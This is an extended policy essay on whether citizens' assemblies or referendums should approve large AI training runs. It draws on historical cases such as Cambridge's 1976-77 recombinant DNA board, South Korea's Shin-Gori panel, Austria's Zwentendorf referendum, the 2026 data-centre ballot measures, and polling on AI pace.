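An impact review makes officials explain a decision, while a citizens' assembly could let ordinary people make it. An assembly consists of a few dozen to several hundred people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it, and then report or decide. By November 2021 the OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies, according to DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes them. Their subjects ranged from abortion to infrastructure. Most could only make recommendations, and none has decided whether a company may train an AI model.

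### From the lottery to the vote

Sortition, or selection by lottery, is meant to make a small body resemble the whole population. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* explains that everyone should have a roughly equal chance of a seat. Organizers usually hold two draws. They first invite a large random sample, most of whom decline or never answer. They then draw the members from those who accept, using quotas for age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. The quotas are necessary because volunteers are not typical of the population. If graduates make up 40 percent of the country but 60 percent of the volunteers, a draw of 150 people without quotas would seat about 90 graduates instead of 60.

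Taiwan used this method in 2024 to decide what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with AI. According to Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 members who matched the population statistically. Such matching cannot remove every bias, because people who distrust the government, or cannot get away from a job or a small child, are less likely to volunteer whatever their age or education. Paying members and providing childcare helps those with jobs or children take part, but does little about distrust.

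Members start with a written briefing and then question witnesses. In a well-run assembly, people from opposing sides check the briefing beforehand, and members can ask for witnesses the organizers left out. Facilitators seat members at small tables, draw out quiet people and stop confident ones from taking over, but they give no opinions and have no vote. In Taiwan, each table had ten members, and a member had to persuade the other nine before an idea went further. AI software helped run the discussion but took no part in it.

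Finally, the members vote, preferably by secret ballot, and publish a report that gives the minority's reasons as well as the majority's. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the result as a separate stage that the organizers have to plan for. Governments often handle that stage badly. The 150 members of the French climate convention produced 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to put forward "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours governing advanced AI through such bodies, says that more than 60 percent are now in force. In 2021, however, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

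### An assembly for the example run

Suppose a statute required an assembly's approval for the example run. The members could be asked, "May this company pretrain a model with up to 3×10^27 operations and post-train it for 60 days and, if so, on what conditions?" They could then refuse the run, approve it as proposed, or insist on a smaller run, a delay or better security.

An assembly of 150 would be large enough to reflect the public when opinion leans clearly one way. If every American heard the same evidence as the members and 60 percent then approved the run, a random sample of 150 would contain a majority in favour more than 99 times in 100. If only 52 percent approved, the sample would lack that majority about one time in three, and a sample of 1,000 would lack it about one time in nine. Tang says that samples of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same thing, which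 is fair for lopsided questions but not for close ones.

Requiring a two-thirds majority, or 100 of the 150 votes, would protect against an unlucky draw. If 49 percent of the informed public would approve a run, the chance of drawing an assembly that approves it by two-thirds is around 1 in 100,000. But if 70 percent would approve, the assembly would still refuse about one time in six. The rule makes sense if wrongly permitting a run is much worse than wrongly delaying it.

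The order of voting also matters. Suppose 50 members want to approve the run as proposed, 42 would approve it only with conditions, and 58 want to refuse it. On a single three-option ballot, refusal would come first, although 92 members prefer some version of the run to none. It would be fairer to settle the conditions by majority vote and then hold a yes-or-no vote on the run with those conditions. The run would still fail in this example, but because it fell at least eight votes short of the announced threshold rather than because its supporters were split.

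The witnesses would include the company's engineers, government testers who had tried to steal the weights of its current model, medical researchers who wanted to use the new one, and specialists who thought the run was too dangerous. The company could choose a third of the witnesses and a publicly funded opponent another third. The assembly's members could choose the rest after the first weekend, when they would have a better idea of what information they lacked.

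A panel that disbands after deciding one case might also avoid the constitutional limits on who may appoint federal officers, because its members would be more like jurors than officers. No court has ruled on a body like this, though.

### One panel, a rotating body or general conditions

A new panel for each run would be hard to lobby, because nobody would know its members until shortly before it met, and they would have no careers in the field to protect. But each panel would have to learn the subject from the beginning, and after it dissolved, someone else would have to check whether the company followed the panel's conditions.

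A standing assembly would gain experience. If 150 members served two-year terms and a quarter left every six months, most would already have considered an earlier run when a new application arrived. Paris has had a permanent citizens' assembly since 2021. Its members draft measures together with the city, which Chwalisz, MacLeod and colleagues discuss as a way to get from recommendations to implementation. However, AI companies would know who the members were throughout their two-year terms and could court them, much as they could a licensing board. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several juries working in parallel, which would at least force a lobbyist to win over more people.

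An assembly could also set conditions every year or two and leave officials to judge each application against them. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies to have the authority to set binding goals and constraints for the technology. This arrangement works best for large numbers of runs, since nobody could convene an assembly for each. But the members who set the conditions would never see the example run, and officials would have to decide every point the conditions left open.

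### What current proposals would let an assembly decide

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), wants the public to decide what AI is for and what it should never do. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for a global citizens' assembly, but Landemore now thinks there may be too little time to begin with one. She instead proposes that chatbots with about a billion users each ask people around the world for their views and turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. Groups would then debate the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text.

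The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She also concedes that the first stage could distort what people say. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with a survey of 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She answers that the slower stages, in which people argue with each other, would correct the draft. That will happen only if someone funds those stages once the companies have a text they like.

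In September, Landemore and Tang (2026) called for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They see it partly as a way to reassure rivals who would all prefer to slow down together. A decision on pace would be closer to authorizing training than a decision on values, since a limit on how fast models may grow would stop some runs. But the members would not have considered any of those runs individually.

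An assembly of humanity would also come much closer to satisfying the all-affected principle than a national one. If it had 1,000 members allocated by population, about 40 would be Americans. A veto would let it stop an American company's training run over the objections of every American member, so it is hard to imagine Congress granting one.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a standing People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans chosen by lot. They would train for three months, serve for two years, and select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidate texts. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions. It could refuse and sell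 to other customers, so the council could influence a model's values but not whether the company trained it.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect local assemblies and global deliberation to international negotiations on AI. The campaign argues, in the executive summary published in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash if the people affected have no part in it. It published a white paper in July 2026 and then made recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. These assemblies would inform negotiators of people's experiences and priorities but would not rule on training.

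None of the four proposals would have an assembly decide on the example run. This may simply reflect a view that values are the more important question, but there is also an argument that assemblies should not decide individual cases.

### Acceptable risk and technical cases

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it. They can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would not ask them to diagnose a technical incident, because that requires speed and specialist knowledge, and explaining the details to a large group could spread dangerous information.

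Deciding whether to authorize a training run lies somewhere between those tasks. There is no incident to diagnose, and the company knows its plans long before the run starts. But the decision depends both on how much risk to accept and on technical facts that experts dispute.

If an assembly sets a numerical limit and experts apply it, the decision can fall to whoever chooses between conflicting risk estimates. Suppose the assembly allowed no run with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. If one team put the example run's risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000, the run would be allowed under the first estimate and prohibited under the second. Such a gap is likely, since even NASA's estimates for Cassini changed enormously within two years.

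Conditions that officials can check would leave them less discretion. An assembly could rule that no company may start a run while an independent team can still steal the weights of its current model. If the team succeeded, the example run would have to wait, and no official would need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Many worries about a new model cannot yet be tested this way, so it still makes sense for an assembly to consider individually the few runs that go far beyond any before them. Criminal juries regularly decide single cases on contested technical evidence, although a trial is about something that has already happened.

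### Cambridge, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that the altered bacteria could escape and make people ill. The city had broad public-health powers over nuisances and causes of sickness, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* explains that it might have been able to use them to prohibit the technique. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up a review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

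The city manager chose the board's members, so they were not selected by lot. Some people had urged him to include supporters and opponents of the research alongside neutral citizens. He rejected this in his report to the council, now in the City of Cambridge's papers, saying that the partisans would spend their time trying to sway the others. Cambridge Day lists seven members, including a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and says that none had experience of biological research. *A Controversy On Tape* gives the number as nine, including a philosopher of science. The board met for four or five months and questioned experts on both sides.

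The board had to judge how dangerous the research was and recommend what the city should do. In December it agreed unanimously that the work could go ahead in laboratories with the second-highest of four levels of containment. Scientists would have to follow the federal guidelines and several stricter rules. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who had opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Opponents in a dispute like this rarely praise a decision that goes against them, so Wald's response counts in favour of the procedure.

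The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, still wanted a ban. The council rejected his proposal, and then all its members, including Vellucci, voted to adopt the board's eight recommendations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The text that the Cambridge City Council enacted in February 1977 required each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures. Institutions also had to put laboratory technicians on their safety committees, which federal guidelines did not require, according to the National Library of Medicine. A new five-member committee would oversee the experiments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

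The review board then fell dormant. In November 1980 the council had to revive it to consider whether companies could use the technique in manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). AI companies would raise new questions more often than every three years, so a law that relied on one-off panels would have to specify who convenes the next one.

Cambridge had advantages that an AI assembly would lack. The feared danger was mostly local, so a city council was a reasonable body to decide. The board could also build on federal guidelines published that June, which matched types of experiment to levels of containment. No comparable guidelines exist for choosing precautions for a training run of 3×10^27 operations.

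### South Korea, 2017

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after promising to stop the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. They were almost 30 percent complete, and the state-owned developer had spent about 1.6 trillion won, or $1.4 billion. Moon suspended the work for three months and promised to accept a citizens' panel's conclusion on whether to cancel the reactors.

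The organizers surveyed about 20,000 people and drew 500 from those willing to take part, balancing them by sex, age and initial opinion on the reactors. The panel had to say whether construction should stop or resume. Its members studied materials from both sides and met for a final three-day session in October, which 471 of them completed. They voted 59.5 to 40.5 percent to resume construction, and 53 percent also wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power.

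Moon kept his promise, although the result went against his position, and work restarted within days. His government also adopted the panel's general advice and cancelled plans for six other reactors, but his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, revived two of them. The panel's decision on one project therefore lasted longer than its advice on policy, which favours asking citizens about single cases. However, construction is harder to reverse than a policy, and a finished AI model would be even harder to reverse.

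The money already spent on Shin-Gori gave the panel a strong reason to approve finishing the reactors. An assembly on the example run could avoid this pressure by voting before pretraining. Moon could order a pause because the state owned the developer, whereas an American president would need a statute to pause a private company's run.

### South Australia, 2016

South Australia's government asked citizens about a project at a much earlier stage. A royal commission had recommended that the state consider storing used nuclear fuel from other countries, estimating that the business could make a profit of more than A$100 billion, and the premier, Jay Weatherill, was interested. A first jury of about 50 people chose the issues for public discussion. A second, of roughly 350 people selected by lottery, then met over three weekends to decide under what circumstances, "if any", the state could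 pursue the idea.

About two-thirds answered that it should not do so under any circumstances. They doubted the financial forecasts and the government's ability to manage such a project, and many objected that Aboriginal communities had not agreed to it. A week later, Weatherill still proposed a statewide referendum, with a veto for the affected Aboriginal community. The opposition had already turned against the project, and without its support he gave up the plan in 2017.

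The jury showed that lay people can refuse a project that a government wants and a long expert inquiry supports. Their refusal may not have been what stopped the project, because the opposition might have done so anyway. Refusing was also easier than it would be for a training run, because nobody had chosen a site or signed up a customer, and no rival state was about to build the same facility. The jurors could turn down the money without worrying that the waste would arrive regardless, whereas members who refused the example run might expect a competitor to train a similar model.

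### Lafont's objection

All three bodies gave advice that elected politicians could reject. If an assembly's vote were binding, everyone else would have to accept the judgement of a few hundred strangers whom they did not choose and could not remove, without having heard what those strangers heard. Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), argues that this demands blind deference.

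Defenders usually answer that the members are people like the rest of us, so they reach the conclusion we would have reached in their place. Lafont replies that an assembly cannot both reflect public opinion and improve on it. The members start with opinions similar to the public's, but the evidence and discussion change their minds, so their final opinions are no longer the public's.

The Korean panel shows how large the gap can be. In the first survey, about 37 percent of the eventual participants wanted to resume construction, 28 percent wanted to stop and 36 percent were undecided. By the end, nearly 60 percent wanted to resume. A Korean who opposed the reactors could reasonably ask why the panel's change of mind should settle the matter for her. She might have changed her mind too after hearing the evidence, or she might have voted to stop, as four in ten members did.

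Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery gives everyone the same chance to hold power, a form of political equality that elections don't offer. For a national assembly, that chance is tiny, though few people could ever win a seat in Congress either. If the United States drew 150 members a year from about 267 million adults, a person's chance of serving over 60 years would be about 1 in 30,000. Nearly everyone would have an equal chance at power but never hold it. Tang accepts part of this point and says that people who were not invited need other ways to take part, including chances to contribute what they know to the assembly's discussions.

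A better reply is that people already defer to bodies they did not choose. They cannot remove a judge or a jury, and hardly anyone has read the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's calculations. Lafont can answer that judges apply laws made by elected legislators, and that voters can punish a president whose regulators fail. This is a good answer if an assembly can decide on any grounds it likes, but a much weaker one if Congress has passed a law that defines which runs need approval, lists the criteria, and lets a later Congress abolish the assembly. Members would then be applying a public law to one case, as jurors do.

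Citizens can also judge whether to defer to an assembly. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that people who lack the time to study an issue can use an assembly as a trusted source. Citizens can check whether its members had anything to gain, whether opponents had a fair hearing, and whether the minority's reasons seem convincing. That supports listening to an assembly, which Lafont also favours. She wants assemblies to challenge officials and start public debates, but would leave the decision to processes in which everyone can take part.

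For the example run, her objection is strongest against a close vote to approve, because the losing side would have to live with a risk that a few strangers accepted. It is weaker against a refusal, which exposes no one outside the company to new danger, though it may deprive some people of a useful medicine. An assembly could therefore have the power to refuse a run by itself but need an elected body to confirm an approval. The company would then need two approvals instead of one, and critics would say the system was designed to refuse runs.

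### Control of the question and the witnesses

Whoever organizes an assembly can influence its answer by choosing the question. If the company's allies in government asked only which of two safety plans the example run should follow, even members who opposed the run would help it proceed. Opponents could just as easily ask whether the company may "gamble with human survival," and the assembly would probably refuse.

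South Australia's question described nuclear waste as an "opportunity", but it also included the words "if any", which allowed the jury to say no, and most members did. A clear option to refuse may matter more than neutral phrasing, since members have time to notice slanted language but cannot vote for an answer they are not offered. The Korean question limited members to deciding whether to finish two reactors, so they could not decide whether the money would be better spent on something else.

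The choice of witnesses is harder to police. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists in Cambridge who wanted to continue the research had both better data and a more polished case. A company that can spend $2.5 billion on a run can also afford very polished witnesses, while its critics may be academics with only a day to spare and no access to its systems. Equal speaking time would not correct this imbalance, so the assembly should fund the critics' research, and its staff should have the power to demand documents.

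The members of Frazier's council would be free to choose among the constitutions, but their choice could depend a lot on their preparation, because people with a stake in the outcome would have taught them the subject. Experts from government and industry would compile the three-month course, AI companies would write some of the constitutions on offer, and the government's testing body would evaluate the submissions. Letting the public submit texts with 100,000 signatures is a useful safeguard, although gathering that many signatures is easier for an organization with money.

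A lottery could also choose the people who set the agenda. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members have all served on an earlier assembly, and they pick the topics for new ones and follow up on the recommendations. For AI training runs, former assembly members could write the question for each run, hire the facilitators and approve the witness list. They would know from experience where the organizers had steered them, and the company could not predict which of them would be in charge when it applied.

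## Referendums

Lafont objects to binding assemblies because they leave most citizens out of the decision. A referendum would let every voter help decide on the example run. But most voters would know much less about the run than assembly members would, and they could only answer the question on the ballot.

### Four kinds of vote

In a mandatory referendum, the law requires a public vote before certain acts can go ahead. Switzerland must hold one whenever it amends its constitution. In November 2026, voters in Grove City, Ohio, adopted a similar rule for individual projects. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the city's voters must now approve any development that takes up more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A national statute could likewise require a vote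 on every training run above a set size.

A petition referendum lets citizens challenge a decision that officials have already made. Swiss voters can force a national vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Sometimes a petition succeeds without a public vote. In Mason, Michigan, campaigners submitted 700 signatures against a city data centre ordinance they considered inadequate, and the council repealed it in March 2026 without putting it to voters, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. For the example run, a licensing board would decide first, and opponents of its permit could then try to force a public vote.

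In a citizens' initiative, members of the public write a proposal and collect signatures to put it on the ballot. Initiatives work better for general rules, such as a ban on runs above 10^27 operations, than for single runs, because a company can start a run before anyone outside has heard of it. An American initiative against one named company might also violate the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish someone without a trial.

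In an advisory vote, the government asks for the public's opinion and remains legally free to ignore it, though doing so can be politically difficult. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union was advisory, but Parliament implemented the result.

The United States has none of these votes at the national level, although about half the states allow initiatives. It came closest to adopting one in January 1938, when the House of Representatives voted 209–188 against taking up the Ludlow Amendment, which would have required a national vote before most declarations of war. China has no national referendum either, and Germany and Japan provide for one only on constitutional questions.

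Congress could probably organize an advisory vote by statute. A binding vote is legally harder, because the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. Congress might instead write the permit law itself and make each permit depend on a public vote. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made federal tobacco inspection compulsory at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. Nobody has tried this with the whole electorate.

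### Two ballot questions for the example run

Suppose a licensing board has approved the example run and the voters must have their say. The ballot could ask either of these questions:

- **Question A:** "May the company train an AI model with up to 3×10^27 operations, on the board's conditions?"
- **Question B:** "Should the law forbid the company to train an AI model with up to 3×10^27 operations, on the board's conditions?"

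Under Question A the run needs a majority of yes votes to start, and under Question B it needs a majority of yes votes to be stopped. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, which seems the safer choice. If 45 voters in 100 want the run, 40 oppose it and 15 are unsure and vote no, the two questions produce opposite results:

| Voters | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 who want the run | Yes | No |
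| 40 who oppose it | No | Yes |
| 15 who are unsure | No | No |
| Result | 45–55, so the run cannot start | 40–60, so the run goes ahead |

Small changes in wording could matter as much. If Question A described the model as one "that could help to find new medicines", six of the unsure voters might switch to yes, and the run would be approved with 51 votes. Calling the run "the largest training run in history" could have the opposite effect.

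Before Britain's 2016 referendum, the Electoral Commission advised against a yes-or-no question, and the ballot offered "remain" and "leave" instead. A ballot on the example run could offer "allow the run" and "do not allow the run". The law would still have to specify what happens after a tie or, if it required a minimum turnout, when too few people voted.

### Austria, 1978

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. The plant had cost $425 million, according to The Press' *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978). It already had every permit it needed when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided to hold the vote, according to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* by PLAGE, a group that opposed the plant.

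Kreisky, a Social Democrat, had wanted parliament to settle the matter with the support of the conservative People's Party. Bayer explains in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that the conservatives withdrew from the talks because they saw a chance to make nuclear power an election issue. Kreisky turned to a referendum so that his party would not bear sole responsibility for the plant. Parliament passed a law permitting the start-up, and the ballot, reproduced in Wikipedia's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, asked whether the law should take effect. Like Question A, the measure therefore required a majority of yes votes.

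Trade unions and employers' associations joined the government in campaigning for a yes vote. PLAGE recalls that their best argument was the money already spent. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences, although its leader backed a no vote. About two weeks before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. This made People's Party members especially active against the plant, according to hdgö's *1974–1978*, a page from the national museum of contemporary history.

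Polls had predicted a clear yes, but 1,606,308 people voted no and 1,576,839 voted yes, a difference of less than one percentage point. Turnout was 64.1 percent. Bayer attributes the defeat mainly to the People's Party, whose many pro-nuclear supporters had no instruction to vote yes and often stayed at home. Vienna, about 35 kilometres from the plant, voted yes. The highest share of no votes, 84.4 percent, came from Vorarlberg at the other end of the country, where people had spent years protesting against a planned Swiss reactor just over the border.

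Kreisky accepted the result, and in December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. By the early 1980s, however, polls showed that the public favoured starting the plant, and the main parties agreed that only a second referendum could allow it. In March 1985 parliament voted 91 to 90 for a motion to hold one, short of the two-thirds majority required. The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended the debate, and Zwentendorf never operated.

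South Korea's citizens' panel chose to finish two reactors that were 30 percent complete, but Austria's voters rejected the Zwentendorf reactor when it was ready to run, so money already spent does not always decide the outcome. Rejecting Zwentendorf eliminated the risk of an accident there, while rejecting the example run would leave Americans exposed to a similar model trained abroad.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

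Americans have begun to vote on the data centres where companies train AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

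Bonatesta counts 27 successful measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require a public vote on one site if the project there costs more than $450 million. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, including four to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Opponents therefore won whether they needed a yes or a no vote, so the form of the question matters less when opinion is this lopsided.

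*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about data centers' demand for water and electricity, noise, the loss of land and pressure on the local grid. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organizer in Florida says people brought up their utility bills almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also describes anger that companies tend to put polluting sites in Black and other minority communities. All these objections are to the data center itself and would apply equally if its chips ran a video service.

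A town can block a data centre without stopping a training run. Trapnell lists four Ohio cities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. The example run would draw about 525 megawatts, 21 times that limit, so none of the four could host it in a new building. But the company could build in another state, rent chips in an existing centre, or spread the run over 21 smaller sites, although slower connections between the chips would make training over many sites less efficient.

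The votes often come too late to stop even the data centre itself. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*), but the measure applied only to future projects. A 1.3-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and Oracle was already under construction there, and it could supply more than twice the power the example run needs.

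If hundreds of towns refused, chips would become scarcer and some runs would start later or move abroad. Voters would have slowed AI without judging any particular run. The shortage would also affect every other use of the chips, including harmless ones. To veto the example run, voters would need a law that applied to the computation wherever it took place.

### What the polls measure

National polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while 8 percent said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63 percent called the pace too quick in February.

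Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that, in a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, 67 percent favoured and 16 percent opposed temporarily pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until there are stronger regulations. The wording probably raised support somewhat, because it mentioned that "some experts" had proposed a pause but not that others opposed one or what the drawbacks would be. However, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that registered voters preferred rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI, based on a survey of 1,741 in February 2026.

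Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives. *The AI Safety Majority*, published by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the choices were mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 percent chose standards and only 21 percent chose the ban. A ballot that let people only allow or refuse the example run could therefore leave out the option most of them want, a run with strict safeguards. The board should settle those safeguards before the vote.

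There is less evidence on requiring approval. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the same survey asked whether government review of the most capable models before release should be voluntary or required. In every forced choice the institute offered, more respondents chose the option with required safeguards. But a company can undergo a required review without needing permission, and a review before release comes after training.

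People are also unsure who should decide. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, 52 percent wanted the federal government to lead AI regulation, 15 percent preferred the states, and 33 percent were not sure. AP-NORC found that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Voters in a Fox News poll were divided over whether Congress should control AI development or the industry should monitor itself.

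None of these majorities authorizes or forbids anything. Many people who think AI is moving too fast might still approve the example run after hearing about its purpose and security. At Zwentendorf, polls suggested a yes vote both before the referendum and a few years later, but the only binding vote was no. Polls are more useful for deciding whether to hold a referendum than as a substitute for one.

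### Uninformed voters and the Oregon review

With around 150 million people voting, one vote would almost certainly not change the result, so nobody has much reason to spend a weekend studying the example run. Many would follow their party or a television advertisement. The main advantage of assemblies over referendums is that assembly members have more reason to study the run.

Oregon has tried to combine a citizens' panel with a popular vote. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about 20 voters chosen by lottery spend four or five days studying one ballot measure. They question both sides and write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter. The procedure avoids Lafont's objection because the panel only advises the electorate, which makes the decision. *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) argues that busy voters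 can follow such a panel more safely than a party, because the panelists are people like them who have studied the question.

Gastil, Knobloch and Richards found in *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (2015) that reading the statement increased voters' knowledge in every review they studied. In 2014 the average gain was larger than the knowledge gap between voters with a college degree and those with only a high school diploma. But only 36 percent of Oregon voters read the statements that year.

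The effect on votes is less certain. In 2010 a panel opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences by 21 to 3, yet 57 percent of voters approved it. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment in which reading a statement from that election changed how people intended to vote, and a telephone survey with mixed results. Even a modest effect could decide a close referendum. If 36 percent of voters read a statement and one in ten of them switched from yes to no, the margin would shift by about seven points, far more than the margin in the Zwentendorf referendum.

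Such small panels are unreliable on close questions. In 2014 an Oregon panel opposed labels on genetically modified food by 11 to 9, while a Colorado panel supported them by the same margin. For the example run, a panel of 150 would be more reliable, and it could report only the facts and arguments it found convincing, without its own vote. It would also need public funding. The Oregon reviews relied on private funding, according to Scholars Strategy Network.

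### Campaign money

A company planning to spend $2.5 billion on pretraining could spend another $125 million on advertising and add only 5 percent to the cost. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot initiative that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and they won with nearly 59 percent of the vote. Hashim and colleagues expect campaign spending on AI to be far higher in 2028 than in the 2026 midterms.

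The better-funded side of a referendum can still lose. In 2024 supporters of ranked-choice voting in Oregon raised $10.7 million and their opponents raised $14,115, yet the measure failed, according to Ballotpedia's *Contributions to Oregon ballot measure campaigns*. Spending usually works better against a measure than for one, because opponents can win over unsure voters by creating doubt. The company would therefore have a harder task under Question A, where it needs people to vote yes, than under Question B.

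The data-centre votes also suggest that wealthy companies struggle to win over people who already feel strongly. Fewer voters have a settled opinion on training runs, so advertising could have more influence on votes about them. Congress could not simply ban the advertising, because in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against corporate spending on referendums. Congress could instead fund an opposing campaign and send every household a statement like Oregon's.

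### Mixed motives and repeated votes

People can use a referendum to vote on something other than the question on the ballot. Pelinka (1983) observes in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* that the Zwentendorf campaign turned into a contest between the government and the opposition. Kreisky's hint about resigning made this worse. A vote on the example run could likewise become a vote on the president, the company's chief executive or electricity prices.

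However, ordinary elections mix far more issues, so a referendum is still the clearer signal. Austrians also judged Kreisky's power plant separately from his government. Six months after rejecting the plant, they gave his party its best result since the Second World War. Holding the vote apart from other elections might help voters focus on the training run, though turnout would probably be lower.

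The frequency of votes would be a bigger problem. If Epoch AI's projection is right, roughly one new model a week will pass 10^26 operations between 2027 and 2030. Turnout is often below half even in Switzerland, which holds national votes on up to four days a year. A referendum on every such run would soon attract only the company's supporters and its most determined opponents.

If a referendum were held only each time the largest training run grew tenfold, and the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, there would be a vote about every 17 months. A petition rule would instead select runs by how controversial they are. Requiring signatures from the same share of the electorate as Switzerland does would mean about two million signatures in the United States, and a well-funded rival of the developer could pay people to collect them.

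### Voters in other countries

An American referendum would leave out people in other countries, as would an American licensing board or assembly. But a board or assembly can at least hear foreign witnesses and explain why it overruled them, while voters do not have to listen to anyone or give reasons.

Foreigners can still apply pressure through their own governments. The people of Vorarlberg, in Austria, had no vote on the Swiss reactor planned near their border in the 1970s. About 20,000 of them demonstrated against it, and Bayer reports that the Austrian government felt compelled to oppose the project. Switzerland never built the reactor. For the example run, the official voters' pamphlet could include a page written by other governments to present their citizens' views, though those citizens still could not vote.

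## How long approval takes and how long a run takes

A national vote takes months to organize, while the example run would finish pretraining in 100 days. Most permit procedures are also slower than the runs they would cover. Approval could still come in time, because a company can apply before its chips are free and a law for AI need not copy the timetable of a reactor licence. Critics of public approval, however, conclude from such comparisons that the public's answer would always come too late.

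### Run lengths and run counts

Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that the training time of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 80 days to train in 2024, judging by the chip-hours Meta reported. If the trend has held, a frontier run now lasts more than seven months, longer than the example run's 160 days. This is an extrapolation because few companies publish their training times.

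Runs cannot keep getting longer for ever. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A longer run performs more operations, but it also has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years does useful work in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement at threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for the computing that a dollar buys, so

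L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

On Epoch AI's median estimate, runs will reach that length in May 2027.

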